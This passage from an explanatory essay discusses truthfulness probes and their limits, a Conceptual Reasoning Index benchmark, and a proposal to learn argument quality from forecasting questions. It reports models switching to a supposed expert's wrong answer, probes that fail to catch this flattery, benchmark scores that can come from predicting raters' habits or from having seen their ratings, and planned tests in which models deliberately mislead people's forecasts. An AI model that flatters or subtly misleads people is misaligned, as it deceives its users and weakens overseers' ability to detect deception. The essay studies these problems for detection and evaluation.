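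A probe can also respond to a statement's wording rather than its truth. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published probes with classifiers given only the wording. On most sets of true and false statements, wording alone predicts the label little better than chance, so the probes must be using something else. But when researchers trained the wording classifier and the probes on "larger than" statements and tested them on "smaller than" ones, the classifier got every answer wrong, a probe on a 13-billion-parameter model was right only 7% of the time, and one on a 70-billion-parameter model was right 55% of the time.

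*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of statement (definitions, empirical facts, logical truths, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements) transferred well to the others. The researchers then asked a model science questions, repeated them after a supposed expert had stated a right or wrong belief, and selected the cases where the model switched to the expert's answer. On these flattering falsehoods, the probes' AUROC was only about 0.55.

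These probes failed where a developer would most need them, because a model that changes its answer to suit the user is doing something close to predicting its raters. A probe trained on all the kinds of statement together did well on each, which suggests a more general direction exists. But training it required labelled examples of the flattery, and developers can't supply such examples for a kind of deception they have never detected.

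Ordinary chat training may make probes transfer even less well to flattery. In a 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on the other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on flattery before chat training and 0.62 after it. The general direction may also have little to do with how the model produces answers, since pushing the model's activations along it slightly reduced confidence in correct answers.

Better labels can help. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, noted that a probe can detect wrong answers by superficial features such as length. They added "True" or "False" to each of a model's own answers and trained the probe to say whether the added word was right. Every answer appeared with both words, so its length and style no longer predicted the label:

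| Model's answer | Added word | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | Match |
| Correct | False | Mismatch |
| Wrong | True | Mismatch |
| Wrong | False | Match |

The probes were trained on one set of trivia questions and tested on two new sets, using three small models. They beat ordinary probes in five of six comparisons, but some of the gain may be because the ordinary probes read the activations at a different word. AUROC was 0.68–0.74 on one new set and 0.57–0.68 on the other, which is better than chance but far too low to rely on for a single answer.

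*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tested probes on 16 models and found that probes with only two categories often confidently labeled a statement true or false when it was neither. A probe with more categories did better, which is another reason to keep a separate label for such statements.

Probes can also fail to separate truth from human belief, which is the problem they are meant to solve. If people label every training statement correctly, a direction for "true" and a direction for "people believe this" fit the labels equally well. Ying and colleagues' ethical examples are behaviours that people generally recognise as ethical, so a probe trained on them can't separate moral truth from moral consensus. Developers have to test both probes and judge models on items where most people are wrong.

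### What a Conceptual Reasoning Index score means

Cooper and colleagues combine several of these tests in their Conceptual Reasoning Index. LMCA, the agreement with experts' ratings of critiques, counts for 60%. ACCoRD counts for 20%, and so does DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. The estimated ceiling is about 91, because noise in the human ratings limits LMCA to roughly 85:

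0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect LMCA to start becoming less useful for telling the best models apart around August 2027.

The index mixes different abilities, so a model that raised its ACCoRD score from 60 to 90 would gain six points on the index without getting any better at judging critiques. A developer who wants a model to judge arguments should therefore look at the LMCA score separately.

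A model with a high LMCA score can rate an unfamiliar critique much as these experts would. If the experts can demonstrate their answer, as with the two critiques of Aunt Dahlia's argument, agreement with them is good evidence that the model followed the reasoning. But when a rating rests on intuition, agreement shows only that the model's rating fits the experts' intuition. A model that rates critiques well may still be unable to write good ones or weigh many of them to reach a conclusion.

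If the estimated ceiling is right, a score well above 85 would be a warning that the model is predicting the raters' personal habits or has seen their ratings.

Below the ceiling, the most useful items are those on which the model and the raters differ most. A developer could show new experts both ratings, each with a reason written in the same style, without saying which came from the model. If the experts often prefer the model's rating, the model is doing more than copying the raters. Unlike the rewording checks on the LMCA-trained judge, this comparison can reveal biases the model copied from the raters, if the new experts don't share them.

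### Learning from forecasts which arguments work

Lukas Finnveden, one of the LMCA raters, proposes a way to judge arguments by more than expert opinion. In his essay for Forethought, he groups forecasting questions by how soon their answers will be known. Models can write, answer and check vast numbers of questions about tomorrow's news, and can learn habits from them that nobody can put into words. Questions about the next 1–12 months provide less data, but enough to compare ways of reasoning. For questions more than a year ahead, he expects that there will be no answers to train on and that training will rely on human feedback.

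His idea is to use the middle group as a laboratory:

1. Developers instruct different systems to reason in different ways, for example by analogy or from how often similar events have happened before.
2. They check that each system really reasoned as instructed.
3. When the answers arrive, they compare the systems' accuracy.
4. They teach models the methods that worked, and tell human raters about them.
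5. Raters use these lessons to judge arguments about questions that nobody can check.

Suppose systems that argue by analogy turn out to be badly overconfident on 1,000 questions about politics and technology. A rubric for rating arguments about 2060 could then give analogies less weight. Finnveden wants lessons like this one, which people can understand. If the only result were a 100,000-word prompt that happened to work, nobody could judge whether it would also work on other questions.

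He would also have a team instruct models to mislead people about forecasts as subtly as possible. If people with such an adviser make terrible forecasts without noticing, developers should assume that a deceptive model could mislead them about long-range questions too. This would measure the danger Wen and colleagues were looking for, using questions whose answers eventually become known.

Step 5 is the weak point. Most things stay the same over a few months, so expecting little change may work very well for predicting next spring but very badly for 2060. The gap is wider in philosophy, because past frequencies help predict elections but don't help anyone decide whether Aunt Dahlia's second premise is a moral claim.

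Finnveden's supporters can reply that people must have learned to reason about philosophy through some transfer of this kind, since evolution selected human brains for practical success. That makes some transfer plausible, but it doesn't show which lessons carry over. Philosophy may also require kinds of reasoning that forecasting never uses.

Developers can partly test whether lessons from questions with checkable answers carry over to ethics. They could take lessons from one-year economic forecasts and see whether these improve judgements about old scientific disputes. They could also give the lessons to a model trained only on old text and check its 30-year forecasts. If the lessons fail in these tests, raters have little reason to apply them to ethics. Success would strengthen the case for doing so, but the case would still rest on analogy, because no future event will show whether utilitarianism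 is true.
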